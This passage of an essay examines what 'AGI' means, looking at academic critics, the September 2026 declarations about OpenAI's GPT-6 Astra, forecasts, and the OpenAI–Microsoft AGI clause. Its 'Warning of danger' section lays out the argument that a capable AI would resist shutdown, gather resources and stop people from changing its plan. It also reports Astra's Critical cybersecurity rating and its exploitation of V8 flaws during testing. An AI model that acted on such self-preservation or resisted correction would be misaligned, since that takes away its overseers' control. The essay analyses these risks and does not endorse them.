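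Their evidence about reliability is better. In one experiment they describe, people and language models judged how trustworthy news sources were. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold a firm judgment while the models tended to give a confident one. So agreement in easy cases doesn't show that models will handle harder ones as people do. Chen and colleagues answer a similar complaint, that models make things up, by pointing out that people have false memories and biases too. This shows that errors don't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't show that the models' errors are as easy to anticipate as a coworker's.

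The critics also dismissed early proofs by AI as recombinations of known techniques, but that criticism of AI's mathematics is harder to make after the proofs of autumn 2026. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The estimate is weak evidence about what machines can do, because companies may be slow to adopt even a very capable machine.

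Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026). He argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do. He considers it a sufficient explanation of what language models do that engineers designed them to predict tokens. He allows that AGI may be possible, but he would accept it only if a machine's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behavior.

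No working computer could pass that test, because its mechanism always accounts for what it does. By the same test, if neuroscientists one day explained the whole brain, we would have to conclude that nobody was intelligent. The reasoning is wrong because explaining an ability doesn't remove it. Arithmetic fully explains a chess program's moves, and the program still plays well. Knowing the mechanism does matter when it helps us predict where a machine will fail. If we know that a program only looks up stored answers, we can predict that it will fail on questions that nobody stored. But if we know only that a language model predicts tokens, we can't predict which questions it will get wrong.

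### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Earlier that year, he had said he was "70 to 80%" of the way there, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its results would still be uneven.

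Three days after the release, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and that Huang had called the milestone senseless on an earnings call in August. His interest in selling chips is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

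According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus thought Astra met one or two of the ten items on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. Still, it lets other people dispute Marcus's verdict item by item, which they can't do with Huang's.

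Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is about words or facts by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. The test is easy to apply to Huang's earlier announcement, in March. He counted an agent as AGI if it could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars, but said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. Without the term "AGI", a skeptic could dispute little except whether an agent could make that app.

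Brockman and Marcus disagree about more than the meaning of a word. Both think Astra is a real advance, and both can accept its two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. But Marcus expects many failures in open-ended work, and users will find out whether he is right. OpenAI's launch materials didn't settle that question. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work, although the company's charter defines AGI by such work. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 59.3 percent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on one that requires a model to automate a whole workflow. Unless those benchmarks are unusually hard for people too, the scores don't suggest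 that Astra could already take over most jobs.

| Who disagrees | Facts still in dispute | What depends on the word |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues | How well models cope with unfamiliar situations | Whether AGI needs lasting goals of its own |
| Chen and colleagues, Vannacci | Almost none | Whether a known mechanism rules out intelligence |
| Brockman, Marcus | How reliable Astra is in open-ended work | How much of that work AGI has to do |
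| Huang in March, his critics | Whether an agent could create such an app | Whether that would be enough for AGI |

More testing could settle the middle column of the table, but not the last one. Chen and his co-authors compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked a question. People who think AGI must start projects on its own can agree with them about everything such an oracle does and still refuse to call it AGI.

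### Forecasts

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to decide what event to put a date on, and the choice can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but for full automation of labor it was 2116. Part of the review's explanation is that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to work.

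That explanation doesn't fit the survey's wording, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. For high-level machine intelligence, researchers estimated when unaided machines would outperform people in every possible task. For full automation, they estimated when every occupation would become automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Most of the 69-year gap must come from how researchers react to the two wordings. Perhaps they think of benchmarks when they read "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they read "every occupation".

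Forecasters need definitions, but precise ones didn't make these forecasts consistent. Other people can also misread a definition when they pass a forecast on. The RAND review, which language models drafted and people checked, describes high-level machine intelligence in one place as beating people at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical person. A reader who applied the second, much lower standard to the 2047 forecast would think the researchers expected slower progress than they did.

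Some disagreements disappear once both sides name the event they mean. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. After American factories first adopted electric power, productivity gains across manufacturing took two to four decades to appear. But the review also finds that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about AI even when they use the same definition, so a better definition won't settle their disagreement about the future.

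### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a lot of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces an agreement under which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies", but its charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract. The $100 billion profit test that Hendrycks and colleagues criticized dates from 2023, according to press reports. The sum was the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to.

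In October 2025, the two companies added a requirement that a panel of independent experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have faced much the same dispute as the readers of *Nature*. If Chen and Marcus had been on it, they could have voted differently on the same test results.

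On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies may now receive one too. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. Quartz (2026) likewise explains that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI to know what the two companies owe each other.

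The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that they had found the term unworkable. But they did replace it with dates and amounts, which a court can apply without settling a philosophical question. The change also meant that declaring AGI had fewer consequences by September, when a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally doing so. He answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". While the clause was in force, such a declaration could have deprived Microsoft of valuable rights. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes, as AI Now had, that AGI is a marketing term.

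### Warning of danger

The best-known warnings about AI don't depend on a theory of intelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), called machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 to measure how strongly something steers the future, in bits:

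log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number of outcomes at least as good as the one it gets).

"Good" here means good by the machine's own goal. If one combination in a million opens a safe, a machine that reliably opens it on the first try scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. The score depends on how we count outcomes, and a machine that can only open safes can score well. Yudkowsky therefore added that intelligence must work efficiently across many domains.

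With the word removed, the argument that all three have made in some form is:

1. Developers build a machine that is better than people at planning and carrying out actions that lead to some result.
2. The result it pursues differs from what people want, because training rewarded something slightly different.
3. For almost any result, it helps to stay switched on, to gain money and computing power, and to prevent people from changing the plan.
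4. So the machine will tend to do these things, and people may be unable to stop it.

The steps of this argument are meaningful, and critics can dispute them as they would any prediction. For instance, they can doubt that a machine will pursue one result for long. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lack persistent goals. If that remains true of later systems, the argument is much weaker, however we define "intelligence".

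The argument still relies on generality. A chess program plans better than any person within its game, but it doesn't resist being switched off, because its plans consist entirely of chess moves. Step 3 applies only to a machine that can take account of off switches, bank accounts and the people who control them. Such a machine could be hopeless at music or plumbing and still be dangerous, so the argument requires less than AGI in one respect. It requires more in another, because the machine has to beat organized groups of people trying to stop it, while AGI only has to match individuals.

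Other warnings depend on much less breadth of ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safety measures to specific dangerous abilities. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Fried explains that such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI reported that during testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, a Google browser engine. The company had already slowed the release to add safety tests, and it restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

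That week, OpenAI's Critical label for Astra determined who could use which of the model's abilities. Brockman's opinion that AGI had arrived led to headlines, but no rule depended on it. The Critical threshold also needs interpretation, because somebody has to decide which systems count as well protected. But testers can attack such systems and see what happens, while no comparable test would show whether Astra is AGI.

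Another weakness of thresholds, which a general warning doesn't share, is that a company can set them only for dangers somebody has thought of. Companies also usually test each ability separately, so they can miss the danger from a broad improvement. For example, suppose a harmful plan has five independent steps, such as breaking into a computer, moving money and persuading an employee to help. If a machine succeeds at each step half the time, the whole plan works with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If its success rate at each step rises to 90 percent, the plan works 59 percent of the time. The danger has grown almost twentyfold, but a company that set every threshold at 95 percent would find that the machine had crossed none of them.

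Warnings about AI that does AI research fall in between. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Chalmers's restatement of his argument showed that people can describe this danger without mentioning intelligence. But the fear that the resulting systems will also outdo people at politics or biology requires the further premise that getting better at AI research brings other abilities with it or lets machines build them quickly. If every ability requires its own data and training, a rapid series of improvements could leave machines far ahead in programming but much less capable elsewhere. The interviewed researchers disagreed about how likely explosive growth is, and those at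 universities were more skeptical than those at the leading AI companies.

Governments that want to act before such a series begins have to choose a trigger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests reconsidering the assumption of slow progress when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. The first is fairly easy to test with projects that outsiders choose. The second could refer to half of the hours, tasks or useful discoveries, so a government would have to choose one before writing the trigger into law.
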